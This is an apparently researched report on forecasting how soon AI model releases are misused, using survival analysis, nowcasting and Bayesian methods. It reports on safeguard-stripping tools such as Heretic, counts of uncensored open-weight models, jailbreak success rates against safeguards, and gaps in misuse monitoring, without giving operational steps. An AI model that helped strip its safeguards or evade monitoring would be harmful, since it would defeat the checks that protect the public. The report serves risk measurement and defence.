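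Using the date of discovery as the date of misuse always overestimates the wait between release and misuse. Using the midpoint of the range of possible dates can err in either direction, depending on whether misuse tends to come early or late in the range. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) advises against using the midpoint for this reason.

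The correct formula can't recover detail that the ranges lack. Weibull curves with k = 0.5 and k = 2 fit the ten releases equally well, because both can pass through 0.3 at month 6. The median wait is 2.0 months under the first and 4.6 under the second. Distinguishing between the curves would require narrower ranges or checks at different ages.

The formula also assumes that the ends of the range do not depend on when the misuse happened. This is true of a scheduled check but doubtful for the espionage campaign, where the range ends in mid-September because Anthropic noticed the attackers then. If the company usually notices such attackers within weeks, the campaign probably began late in the range.

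The start of the wait can also be uncertain. For example, partners got Claude Mythos Preview "several weeks" before its announcement. Charniga and colleagues warn that correcting for only one uncertain date when both are uncertain biases the mean. They recommend treating both dates as unknown and equally likely to fall anywhere in their ranges. This works well for ranges of a day or two but less well for long ones.

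### Misuse that has not reached the record

Reporting delay makes misuse look slower to follow a release in two ways. An analyst who uses the report date adds the delay to the time between release and misuse. And when misuse has happened but nobody has reported it yet, the analyst still counts the release as free of misuse.

Epidemiologists have the same problem with recent infections and correct for it by nowcasting, which means estimating the present from incomplete reports. *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* (Johnson, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple version. It arranges cases in a table, with a row for each date on which cases occurred and a column for each length of reporting delay. The older, complete rows show what share of cases is normally reported within each delay. For each recent row, the method divides the count so far by the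 share normally reported by that point. If 4 cases have been reported and the share is 40 percent, the estimate is 4/0.40 = 10. Johnson and colleagues measure the uncertainty by repeating the method for past dates and comparing the estimates with the final counts.

Simple scaling is no help with the first misuse of a single release, because zero divided by 0.40 is still zero. The delay has to go into the survival model itself. If f(t) is the probability density of the first misuse and G(d) is the share of misuses that become public within a time d, then:

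P(no public report by age c) = 1 − ∫₀ᶜ f(t) G(c − t) dt

Suppose the hazard of misuse is 0.1 per month and the reporting delay is exponential with a mean of 3 months. Six months after release, people have misused 45 percent of such models, but public reports of misuse cover only 27 percent of all the models. An analyst who ignores the delay would estimate survival at 73 percent instead of the true 55 percent. If there is no public report of misuse for a model by month 6, there is still a 24 percent chance that somebody has already misused it.

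Incidents with self-driving cars take roughly 10 to 17 times as long as deepfakes to reach the record, based on figures in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. The paper gives a mean delay of 170 days for the cars and 17 days for deepfakes after 2021. The median for deepfakes is 1 day, and comparing it with the mean for the cars would exaggerate the difference. The median for the cars can be estimated from the log-normal distribution that the paper fitted to their delays, in which the logarithm of the delay follows a bell curve. This distribution fitted better than an exponential or a Weibull, and its bell curve has a centre of 2.84 and a spread of 2.59. If the delays are in days, the median is e^2.84, or about 17 days.

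The fitted curve for the cars has a very long tail. Its mean is about 490 days, nearly three times the observed mean, and it implies that 18 percent of reports take more than six months. Yet the paper corrects only the latest six months of counts, because 95 percent of the observed delays are shorter than that. Part of the mismatch between the curve and the observed delays may come from a rule that discards delays of more than five years.

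For deepfakes, the paper used the observed delays directly. The database had captured about 98 percent of incidents within four months, so the correction covers only the last four months. It never multiplies a count by more than five. This cap prevents one early report from being counted as twenty incidents, but it also causes an undercount in any month for which less than a fifth of the reports have arrived.

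Delays measured only in reported cases are too short because an incident from three months ago, for example, can't yet have a delay of a year. This is called right truncation. Charniga and colleagues cite a study of COVID-19 in early 2020 in which the average time from infection to symptoms was 3.49 days before correcting for truncation and 4.69 days after. In a fast-growing epidemic with long delays, the error can reach 50 percent. Growing misuse would also make measured delays too short, since most cases would be recent.

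If analysts underestimate the delay between misuse and its public report, they correct too little for cases not yet reported. For example, if delays are exponential with a mean of 6 months and analysts have followed every past case for only 6 months, 62 percent of the cases they know of will have become public within three months, though the true share is 39 percent. They would then scale up 12 reports about misuse from three months ago to 19 cases, when the best estimate is 31. Analysts can correct for this by dividing the probability of each observed delay by the probability that a delay would be short enough to observe. This requires an assumption about the longest possible delay, which *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number* recommends basing on knowledge of the reporting system as well as on delays already seen.

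Nowcasting estimates how many reports will eventually arrive, so it can't recover misuse that nobody ever reports. The version from Johnson and colleagues also assumes that reporting delays stay the same. If a new law made companies report faster, correcting for the old delays would overcount cases until the estimate reflected the change.

### Misuse that somebody prevented

Google may have stopped an attack with an AI-developed exploit, and AI developers also try to prevent misuse by blocking requests, banning accounts and sometimes withdrawing a model. If they act because misuse is near, the time when observation ends is related to when the misuse would have happened, which statisticians call informative censoring.

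The Kaplan-Meier estimate assumes that releases which drop out of the data were as likely to be misused later as those that remain. If developers withdraw the models that people are closest to abusing, this assumption fails and the estimate overstates the time to misuse.

In a hypothetical group of 100 hosted models, people misuse 20 within six months, developers withdraw another 20 before any misuse, and 60 remain available and free of misuse. If misuse and withdrawal both happen at steady rates, the Kaplan-Meier estimate is that people would have misused 22.5 percent of the models by month 6 if developers had withdrawn none. But the true figure could be from 20 percent, if nobody would have misused the withdrawn models in that time, to 40 percent, if people would have misused all of them.

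These limits are known as Peterson's bounds:

P(misuse seen by t) ≤ P(T ≤ t) ≤ P(misuse seen or observation ended by t)

Willems, Beyhum and Van Keilegom (2025) point out in *Bounds for the regression parameters in dependently censored survival models* that the data alone can't give tighter bounds, and that the bounds are usually wide. Data from more releases would make the estimates of the 20 and 40 percent bounds more precise but wouldn't bring them closer together. An analyst can narrow the gap by assuming, for example, that people would have misused half of the withdrawn models by month 6, which gives 30 percent. Shih, Lo and Wilke (2026) stress in *Nonparametric regression with dependent censoring or competing risks* that analysts can't use the data to test any such assumption. The assumption has to rest on other evidence, perhaps the developer's records of why it withdrew each model.

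Shih and colleagues show that the ratio between two features' effects on the time to misuse can be measured without knowing how misuse and withdrawal are linked. For example, the ratio could compare the effect of a model's price with that of its number of users. This holds if neither feature affects withdrawals or their link with misuse. AI releases will often fail this condition, because a feature that makes a model easier to abuse also gives its developer a reason to withdraw it.

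A competing-event model avoids the problem by asking a different question: how likely is misuse to happen, given that developers sometimes withdraw models first? The formula, which also appears in *A nonparametric instrumental approach to endogeneity in competing risks models* (2021), adds up the chance of misuse at each moment for models that have experienced neither event:

P(misuse by t) = ∫₀ᵗ S(u) h₁(u) du

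Here S(u) is the probability that neither misuse nor withdrawal has happened by time u, and h₁(u) is the hazard of misuse. With constant hazards of 0.1 per month for misuse and 0.05 for withdrawal, people misuse 56 percent of models within a year. If developers never withdrew models and the misuse hazard stayed the same, the figure would be 70 percent.

The 56 percent estimate doesn't depend on the hazards being unrelated, so it is safer for a developer that will keep withdrawing models as before. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight release, so that forecast needs the 70 percent estimate, which assumes that the hazards are unrelated, something the data can't test.

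Bans and blocked requests need different treatment because the model stays available. Ending observation when a filter blocks an attack cuts off the data just when misuse was closest. It is better to record the block as a separate event and keep observing, especially since banned users can return, as the operators behind Alibaba's fraudulent accounts did. The resulting estimate applies to the model with its safeguards in place and is a poor guide to the time to misuse if someone removes them.

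### Releases that nobody will ever misuse

The earlier formula for software flaws carries over to AI releases. With p now standing for the never-event share, and S₀(t) for the survival function of the releases that people do eventually misuse, it becomes:

S(t) = p + (1 − p) × S₀(t)

The survival curve levels off at p, the share of releases that are never misused, instead of falling to zero. Leaving p out means assuming that every release is eventually misused, which usually overstates the risk in later years.

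Early on, releases that people will never misuse look the same as those they have not misused yet. The table compares three hypothetical scenarios in which the releases that people will eventually misuse have a constant hazard of 0.05, 0.122 or 0.33 per month.

| Months since release | Free of misuse if p = 0 | Free of misuse if p = 0.5 | Free of misuse if p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 85% | 81% |
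| 6 | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| 12 | 55% | 62% | 71% |
| 36 | 17% | 51% | 70% |

At month 6, survival is the same in all three worlds. At month 3, about 34, 34 and 32 releases in a study of 40 would be free of misuse, and chance alone could easily shift each count by two or three. By the end of year three, people have misused 83 percent of the releases in the first world and 30 percent in the last. A model fitted at month 6 could therefore fit the data well and still be wrong by 50 percentage points about year three.

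The main remedy is to keep watching for misuse until the survival curve has been flat for a long time. But a flat stretch may also mean that investigators have stopped looking, or that misuse requires a tool nobody has built yet. A jailbreak that works on old models could allow a capability to be misused years after release, even if it had been classified as one that never would be. For open-weight models, there may be no date after which misuse is impossible.

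Analysts can avoid much of this trouble by forecasting only as far ahead as they have followed past releases. With two years of follow-up, they can estimate the share misused within two years without knowing p. That doesn't help with longer-term questions, and few of the newest models have been public for even one year.

### Changes in how hard people look

When monitoring improves, investigators find misuse sooner, which can look like faster misuse. Suppose people misuse each released model once a month on average, and investigators notice 5 percent of cases. The first documented misuse then comes after an average of 20 months. If investigators start to notice 20 percent, it comes after an average of 5 months. A Cox model that compared releases from before and after the change would give a hazard ratio of 4, even though the rate of misuse had stayed the same.

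*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI, notes that companies that invest more in detection find more violations, and that their criteria for detecting and reporting may change over time. Counts based on news reports can rise because interest in AI is growing, or fall because incidents that have become routine attract less coverage. According to the paper, underreporting is probably the larger effect.

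News coverage can even rise while the number of events falls. When the self-driving car company Cruise suspended its operations in October 2023, its collisions in California's mandatory reports fell to nearly zero. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* found that the number of self-driving incidents recorded in the AI Incident Database rose in the following months because media coverage had spiked.

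Mengesha and colleagues recommend studying trends because a stable bias distorts them less than it distorts levels. A database that always misses nine out of ten incidents can still correctly show that incidents have doubled. But a stable bias still distorts waiting times. If acts of misuse occur at a steady rate and investigators always miss nine out of ten, the average wait until the first documented act is ten times too long in every year.

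The best remedy is to apply one detection method to the whole period, as Bilge and Dumitras did when they searched years of old download records for malicious files. An AI company could run its newest misuse detector over its old logs, but this works only for hosted models whose logs it has kept. Otherwise, the company could record when each detector came into use and include this in the survival model as a feature that changes over time. But new detectors often arrive together with new AI models, and then the company can't separate their effects using the data.

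Automated monitoring also misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents, though these were operational failures, not misuse.

### How one study adjusted for exposure and attention

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* tried to separate changes in deepfake risk from growth in the use of deepfake tools and from media attention. It covers 296 incidents between March 2017 and September 2025. No one knows how many people use such tools, so as a substitute the study counted the stars, which work much like bookmarks, that GitHub users gave to eight software projects, including the face-swapping programs Roop and FaceFusion. It halved each star's weight every 24 months, since old tools fall out of use. For media attention, it used worldwide Google searches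 for "deepfake".

It then fitted a model for the expected number of incidents μ in month t:

log μ(t) = a + b₁t + b₂t² + b₃M(t) + log E(t)

M is the search index and E is the exposure index built from the stars. Because log E has a fixed coefficient of 1, doubling the exposure doubles the expected number of incidents. The study corrected recent counts for reporting delay and used a negative binomial distribution, which allows for months with unusually many incidents. A rise of one standard deviation in searches was associated with 88 percent more incidents, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect (p = 0.121).

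The "excess risk" in each month is the logarithm of the ratio of the actual count to the expected count. The study describes it as the risk beyond what attention and available tools would predict. But the expected count also includes a time trend, so the model treats part of any smooth growth in risk as expected. The excess risk therefore shows departures from the trend and is a poor measure of how dangerous the tools had become.

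The exposure index may also be a poor measure of use. A star doesn't show that anybody used the tool, and the index covers the eight projects that were most popular in December 2025, so it omits tools that were once popular but have since disappeared. It also omits hosted services such as Grok, which need no download. These choices strongly affect the results at the end of the series. From February to September 2025, the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents per month, the highest rate of any period the study compared, yet the adjusted risk was close to its long-run average because the exposure index had risen so much. The study leaves open whether the actual risk had returned to normal.

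The study's best-known result is a jump in March 2022, which it says coincided with the release of Roop and FaceFusion. But the two tools appeared about 14 and 17 months after the jump. Ecosyste.ms dates Roop's public repository to 28 May 2023 and FaceFusion's to 17 August 2023. Changelog (2023), a daily list of popular software projects, featured FaceFusion on 22 August. The study's appendix also describes Roop as the tool that set off a viral explosion in 2023.

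The timing of the jump is also uncertain. In the study, varying how fast the stars lose weight moved the main break to February 2022 or September 2021. Dividing the original series more finely puts the start of the highest-risk period in January 2023, and the raw number of incidents surged that year. In all of these versions, the adjusted risk was higher after the break than before it, so the rise is better supported than its date. But a waiting time depends on the date. Counting from Roop's release to the March 2022 break would give a lag of about minus 14 months.

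## Which features of an AI release could speed misuse?

People might misuse a release sooner if its weights are open, if it is cheap to run, if its safeguards are weak, or if tools that work with it already exist. In a Cox model, each of these features would be a covariate with its own hazard ratio. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have estimated any of these ratios for AI releases. Plenty of evidence about the features exists, but most of it measures a step towards misuse, such as the number of tools in circulation, rather than how soon anyone did harm.

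### Ready-made tools

Many would-be misusers can't adapt a model themselves, so they have to wait for someone else to do it. The best counts are of open-weight models whose safeguards someone has deliberately removed. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) lists 3,471 original models of this kind that appeared on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, between January 2024 and early March 2026. Other users had repackaged them 8,164 times in formats that suit ordinary computers.

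Heretic, a tool that automatically removes safeguards from models, came out in late 2025. Producers published about 89 stripped models a month in the 22 months before its release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of producers grew from about 640 to more than 1,055. No models made with Heretic appeared in October, but 132 appeared in November, more than half of that month's output.

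Heretic may not explain the whole increase. It accounted for 54 percent of new stripped models in early 2026. If that share held for the whole period, producers were making about 155 models a month without it, well above the earlier rate of 89. Some of those 155 may be unlabelled Heretic models, since a fifth of all the originals carry no sign of how their producers made them.

10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub built on stripped models. Developers were creating about 30 a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth accelerated in mid-2025, months before Heretic, and coincided with the growth of Ollama, a service that distributes models ready to run. This suggests that the difficulty of getting a stripped model working held developers back more than a shortage of such models did. But the study has no comparison group. If applications built on ordinary models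 grew just as quickly, we can infer little about misuse from the rise.

The study classed 411 of the applications, or 25 percent, as explicitly malicious, and the rest as ambiguous. A single AI model sorted them, and no human checked the results. Even a correctly classified application is only a working tool. The counts don't show that anyone used these tools against a victim, so in a multi-state model they describe adaptation.

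Hugging Face records when each model appeared, so an analyst could use the same data to measure the time from each open-weight release to the first version with its safeguards removed. Releases with no such version yet would be right-censored. This would still measure a step toward misuse rather than misuse itself, but it would draw on a full list of releases, which misuse records lack.

### Open weights and the time to an equivalent

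A developer's control over its closed model matters less once an open-weight model can do the same things. Several groups have measured how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government centre CAISI, both tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, covers its successor, GLM-5.3. Lbath and colleagues looked at record-setting models since 2024, and separately at what AI agents had done on real software.

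| Source | Open-weight models | Measure | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking tests | 4 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Index of hacking benchmarks | 6 to 7 |
| Lbath and colleagues | Record-setting models since 2024 | Twelve security benchmarks | About 8 (5.4 to 10.0) |
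| Lbath and colleagues | Any open-weight system | First documented unaided discovery of real flaws | About 10, or 14 at expert accuracy |

The last row gives upper limits, because a model may have had the ability for months before anyone documented it. The estimated lag also depends on the choice of test. Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, while Lbath and colleagues report that CAISI put it about four months behind.

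AISI found that open-weight models were between 6 and 10 months behind leading closed models in 2025, and that the gap had since narrowed. It cautioned that this did not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 soon matched Mythos Preview on one test. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 built complete browser exploits in 12 percent of 410 attempts, compared with 14 percent for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be chance. Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 about four months after Anthropic's partners got access to Mythos Preview.

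These figures all measure the time between one developer releasing a closed model and another releasing a comparable open one, not the time from release to misuse. People may abuse the closed model long before the open one exists, as they did with Claude Code, or they may never abuse the open one.

A survival model can still use the lag to set the date on which the hazard might change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a capability has a misuse hazard of 0.02 per month while only closed models offer it, and 0.1 once an open-weight model does. The chance of misuse within a year is 43 percent if the open-weight model arrives after 8 months, and 59 percent if it arrives after 4. If open weights don't change the hazard, the chance is 21 percent regardless of when the open-weight model arrives. Researchers have measured the arrival date fairly well, but nobody has measured the change in hazard.

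The best evidence on actual misuse comes from image generation. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) state in *International AI Safety Report* that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. This strongly suggests that offenders prefer models they can alter and run unobserved, but it doesn't show how soon after a release the misuse began.

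### Price and hardware

A lower price lets an attacker make more attempts for the same money. In AISI's tests, one long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. The last two are Chinese models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) also put GLM-5.2 at about half the cost of its closed rivals, and reported security researchers' concern that powerful hacking tools were becoming cheaper. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make 71 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro. However, DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far into the network, and extra attempts help little if they all stall at the same point.

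A lower price speeds misuse only by attackers whom the higher price would have stopped. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 per exploit. An established criminal group could afford that, so halving the price might not make it act any sooner, but a lone beginner who wouldn't spend $1,000 might try if an exploit cost $10.

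Hardware requirements could also affect how soon a model is misused. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that the largest open-weight models take expertise to run and fine-tune, which concentrates their risk among well-resourced attackers. This protection is probably temporary. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card trailed the best models by a year or less. People who strip safeguards also favour small models. Of the Hugging Face entries that 10a Labs collected, 41 percent have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that suits laptops and home graphics cards. Attackers don't need their own hardware if a company will run the model for them, as at least one commercial service does with stripped models.

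All of this evidence concerns the cost of trying. No study has checked whether people misuse cheaper releases sooner.

### Safeguards and monitoring

Safeguards make attempts at misuse more likely to fail, and monitoring limits how many attempts a person gets. Bengio and colleagues report developers' own figures showing that attackers who had ten tries at getting around a model's safeguards succeeded about half the time. If each try had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be 6.7 percent. Someone with 50 tries would then succeed 97 percent of the time, but someone whom the developer bans after three tries would succeed only 19 percent of the time. Real attackers learn from their failures and open new accounts, so both figures are probably too low. The calculation still shows why a mediocre safeguard can be useful on a hosted model, where the developer can ban users, but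 help very little on a model that people run at home.

Tests of open-weight models support the same conclusion. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its evaluations of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Moonshot's Kimi K3 helped British and American government testers with exploits and offensive operations without refusing, but it was far behind the leading American systems at hacking. Weak safeguards therefore do not always come with top capability.

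The evidence on misuse itself is only indirect. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied discussions in the cybercrime underground for *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* and found signs that safeguards were keeping new forms of AI-related harm from growing. Lbath and colleagues reviewed identity checks on users of powerful models and found no measured effect on misuse. Nobody seems to have tried to measure one, so this isn't evidence that the checks fail.

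Better detection on hosted models could also reverse a study's result. Suppose people misuse open-weight models twice as often as hosted ones, but investigators notice 5 percent of the cases on open-weight models and 20 percent of those on hosted ones. The hazard ratio for the first documented misuse would then be 2 × 5/20 = 0.5, so open weights would appear to halve the hazard when they had actually doubled it. A study that compares open-weight and hosted releases therefore needs some estimate of how much misuse goes undetected in each group.

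### Criminal demand and the skill still required

Criminals can quickly misuse a model that does a job they already pay for. Hughes and colleagues studied CrimeBB, a collection of more than 100 million posts and messages from the cybercrime underground. They found that early adopters of AI mostly ran schemes that were already highly automated, such as manipulating search rankings, running social media bots and some romance scams. These criminals mainly used mainstream products rather than ones made for crime.

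A study published in March 2026 found little sign that AI had let beginners do skilled work. Experienced criminals used it much as ordinary programmers do, to check errors and look up code. Beginners got little from it because ready-made scripts already did what they wanted. This matters for the skill covariate, because lowering a skill barrier speeds misuse only if the barrier was stopping people. The study excludes state hackers and serious organised crime, and its finding about beginners may already be out of date because it predates GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview.

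*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) found a similar unevenness within fraud. The study covered 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine communities on Dread, a darknet forum, and arranged the communities by stage, from acquiring technical tools to laundering money. AI had spread quickly through the communities that share knowledge but had barely reached those focused on attacking banks, forging documents and moving the proceeds. Forum discussion is at most a step towards misuse, and the difference may arise because AI helps less with those jobs or because the people who do them discuss their methods less.

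There is better evidence that fraudsters use AI. Sundriyal and colleagues cite more than 22,000 complaints of AI-enabled fraud to the FBI in 2025, with reported losses above $893 million. These figures measure the volume of misuse, not how soon it followed any release. In the next edition of their report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say that such harms are well documented but that systematic data on how common they are remain limited.

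An analyst who wants to include demand has to measure it before the release, for example by counting the romance scams reported in the previous year. Excited forum posts about the new model would not be a suitable measure, because they appear only after the release.

### Different attackers, different waits

How much skill someone still needs to misuse a release depends on who they are. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes attackers by six attributes, each with four or five levels: skill with AI, prior knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

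Zhang gives two hypothetical examples. One is a radicalised graduate student in microbiology who works alone, has less than $1,000 and plans over several months. The other is a criminal group of five that has between $50,000 and $1 million and wants results within a week. The student already knows the science and would use a model mainly for planning, while the group would use one to get the knowledge of its targets that it lacks. A cheaper model matters more to the student, and one that needs no preparation to the group.

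The time attribute directly affects the lag between release and misuse. Zhang cites data on 272 American terrorism cases, in which half the planning periods lasted longer than about 95 days. If AI-assisted plots take a similar amount of time, most attacks that a release inspires could not happen in its first three months, however much the model helps.

A hazard ratio estimated for one harm may not apply to another, because the two harms may be within reach of different attackers. If attackers act independently, their hazards add up. Suppose 1,000 unskilled people each have a hazard of 0.0001 per month and ten skilled groups each have a hazard of 0.01, for a total of 0.2. A packaged tool that multiplies each unskilled person's hazard by five, but doesn't help the skilled groups, raises the total to 0.6, a hazard ratio of 3. For a harm that only the skilled groups can cause, the same tool has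 a hazard ratio of 1.

AI developers have no common set of attacker types that a survival model could use. Zhang compared the safety policies of twelve developers. One developer specified a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing, while others wrote only of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" attackers. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek had mostly published no description of attackers.

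### The size of the capability gain

A large gain over existing tools gives attackers a reason to switch to a new model. Trials that compare people with and without AI measure this gain most directly. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial in which novices with several leading models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices with internet search. The trial measured knowledge, which is one step towards a weapon, and it compared the models with internet search rather than with earlier AI. A new release may add little knowledge beyond what existing models provide. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, for example, scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. It may have added to risk mainly by removing controls, since the knowledge was already available in a closed model.

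Attacks on software flaws have not clearly sped up since AI models became much better at hacking in April 2026, and Lbath and colleagues found no source that attributed a measurable share of intrusions to AI agents. But this is a weak test, because their attack data cover only flaws published before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

### What software flaws suggest

Most of these features have a rough counterpart among software flaws, where researchers have been able to estimate hazard ratios.

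| Feature of an AI release | Nearest feature of a flaw | What the AI evidence measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made tools | Public exploit code | A step: tools and applications published |
| Open weights | No close counterpart | Mostly a step: time to an equivalent. For abuse images, the tools offenders choose |
| Price and hardware | Effort needed for an attack | A step: cost of test runs |
| Safeguards and monitoring | Login requirement, early patch | Mostly a step: results of tests. Some signs from criminal forums |
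| Criminal demand | Popularity of the product | Misuse, but its volume and not its timing |
| Skill required | Complexity of the attack | Mostly use by criminals, from forum discussions |
| Capability gain | Severity | A step: benchmarks and trials |

The comparison gives some reason to watch tools closely, because attackers are far more likely to use a flaw that has public exploit code. It also suggests caution about benchmark scores, because severity ratings were poor predictors of which flaws attackers would use.

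The effect of AI tools like Heretic is harder to estimate than the effect of exploit code. Exploit code works on a particular flaw, so an analyst can compare flaws that have it with flaws that don't. Heretic works on many models, and it has been available at the launch of every open-weight model since November 2025 but of none before. An analyst therefore can't separate its effect on new releases from the effect of anything else that changed that month. A comparison with closed models partly solves this problem, because Heretic can't be used on them. If the hazard rose after November for open-weight models but not for closed ones, Heretic would be a plausible cause.

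### Features that arrive together

In August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The model scored 84.5 percent on a benchmark of known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Open weights, a large capability gain and wide publicity arrived almost together. If somebody misuses the model quickly, researchers won't be able to tell from this case alone which of these features sped up the misuse.

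More cases help separate the effects of two features only if some releases have one feature without the other. Suppose every open-weight release in the data is highly publicised, every closed release is obscure, and the open-weight releases have three times the hazard. The data would fit equally well if openness tripled the hazard and publicity had no effect, if publicity tripled it and openness had no effect, or if each multiplied it by about 1.7.

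When features overlap only partly, the estimates become very imprecise. For a feature that half the releases share, the standard error of its log hazard ratio is roughly:

SE(β) ≈ 2 / √(d × (1 − r²))

With 10 misuse events and no correlation between one feature and another in the model, an estimated hazard ratio of 2 for the first feature has a 95 percent interval from about 0.6 to 7. With a correlation of 0.9, the interval runs from about 0.1 to 34, which is too wide to be useful. Narrowing it to between 1.3 and 3 would take about 94 events if the features were uncorrelated and about 490 if the correlation were 0.9.

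Unusual releases are therefore the most informative. Kimi K3 combined open weights and weak safeguards with hacking ability well below the frontier, while Mythos Preview was highly publicised and very capable but stayed closed. Delays between hosted access and the release of weights are also informative, because the model is the same before and after. These delays have been short so far, at 11 days for Kimi K3 and a planned two weeks for GLM-5.3. Few misuse events are likely to fall within them, and even fewer will have dates precise enough to show that they did.

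## How would a forecasting model be built and tested?

A first forecasting model has to be small because there are so few dated misuses. It would cover one kind of misuse across a fixed list of releases and start with a constant hazard, with complications added only when the data can support them.

### Setting up the data

Before looking for misuse, the analyst fixes the cohort, for example every model that six named developers released to the public between January 2025 and June 2026. The analyst also picks one type of harm, such as break-ins to organisations' networks, and a standard of proof, such as confirmation by the developer or the victim.

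Each first misuse needs a date range, and it is easy to lose information when recording it. When Allmendinger and colleagues could place a harm only between two dated events, such as a launch and a report, they recorded only the part of the date that the two events shared. A launch on 24 February 2025 and a report in August 2025 share only the year, so the harm is recorded as "2025", even though it must have happened between late February and August.

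### Choosing the hazard

A discrete-time hazard model uses one row per release per month, so it suits monthly records and lets features such as a suspension or the release of weights change over time. A Weibull curve is more useful when the date ranges are long or the forecast must extend beyond the observed months.

A constant hazard is a special case of both, which makes it a good starting point. The philosopher Toby Ord treated it as the default when modeling how AI systems' success rates fall as tasks get longer, until Gus Hamilton's analysis with a Weibull curve provided evidence against it.

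A small data set can support only a few covariates. *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (Raff, 2021) fitted a Cox model with 34 coefficients to the time needed to reproduce machine-learning papers, using 90 reproductions with known dates. Figures that explain a paper's concept had one of the largest estimated effects, with a hazard ratio of 3.59. The standard error implies a 95 percent interval from about 0.7 to 19, so including such figures might speed up reproduction greatly or slow it down a little. An AI study with ten recorded misuses could hardly support more than one covariate.

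Adding parameters also adds relationships between them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that five parameters have ten pairwise correlations and ten have 45. Most current AI risk models assume that their parameters are independent, an assumption the paper considers rarely justified.

Adding a never-event share to the model is also risky, because a temporary lull in events can look like a permanent plateau. In *No cure for cure models*, Putter and Andersen (2026) simulated 5,000 cases with a hazard that rises and falls in waves, so that events nearly stop for a while and then resume. When follow-up ended in the first lull, the survival curve flattened at about 55 percent. Formal tests supported the plateau and indicated that follow-up had been long enough, even though every case would eventually have had the event. When follow-up ended in the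 next lull, the plateau was at about 25 percent. AI misuse could come in similar waves if it depends on occasional new jailbreaks.

Putter and Andersen prefer to model competing events. In data on 1,406 leukaemia patients, a model that estimates the share of patients who never relapse suggested that this share was slightly higher among older patients. A competing-event analysis gave a more plausible explanation: at any given time, older patients who had not relapsed were more than twice as likely to die as younger ones. Similarly, closed models could appear immune to misuse because developers withdraw them before it happens.

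According to *Testing for Sufficient Follow‐Up in Survival Data With a Cure Fraction*, a plateau in the survival curve can be used to estimate the share of releases that will never be misused only after long follow-up. Most AI releases have not been followed for that long, so a first model should leave this share out.

### A small Bayesian forecast

Suppose a hypothetical cohort has 6 first misuses in 60 release-months. A release-month is one month of observing one release that has not yet been misused.

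A Bayesian analysis combines these data with a prior, which is a probability distribution for the hazard λ before seeing the data. Here the prior is a Gamma(1, 10) distribution. A Gamma(a, b) distribution has a mean of a/b, and b shows how many release-months of evidence the prior is worth. This prior therefore has a mean of 0.1 per month but counts for only 10 release-months. Multiplying it by the likelihood of the data gives:

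e^(−10λ) × λ⁶e^(−60λ) = λ⁶e^(−70λ)

Apart from a constant, the prior times the likelihood is a Gamma(7, 70) distribution, called the posterior. The update adds 6 misuses and 60 release-months to the prior's two parameters. The posterior mean is 7/70, or 0.10 misuses per month.

If λ were known, a new release would go t months without misuse with probability e^(−λt). Averaging this over the posterior gives:

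P(no misuse by month t) = (70 / (70 + t))⁷

The probability of no misuse within six months is (70/76)⁷ = 0.56, so the chance of misuse is about 44 percent. This figure averages over the uncertainty about λ but does not show how large that uncertainty is. The 95 percent posterior interval for the hazard runs from 0.04 to 0.19 per month, which corresponds to a six-month chance of misuse between 21 and 67 percent.

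The forecast also depends on the prior and on whether the records are complete:

| Prior | Data | Posterior | Mean monthly hazard | Chance of misuse within six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma(1, 10) | 6 misuses in 60 months | Gamma(7, 70) | 0.10 | 44% |
| Gamma(1, 50) | 6 misuses in 60 months | Gamma(7, 110) | 0.06 | 31% |
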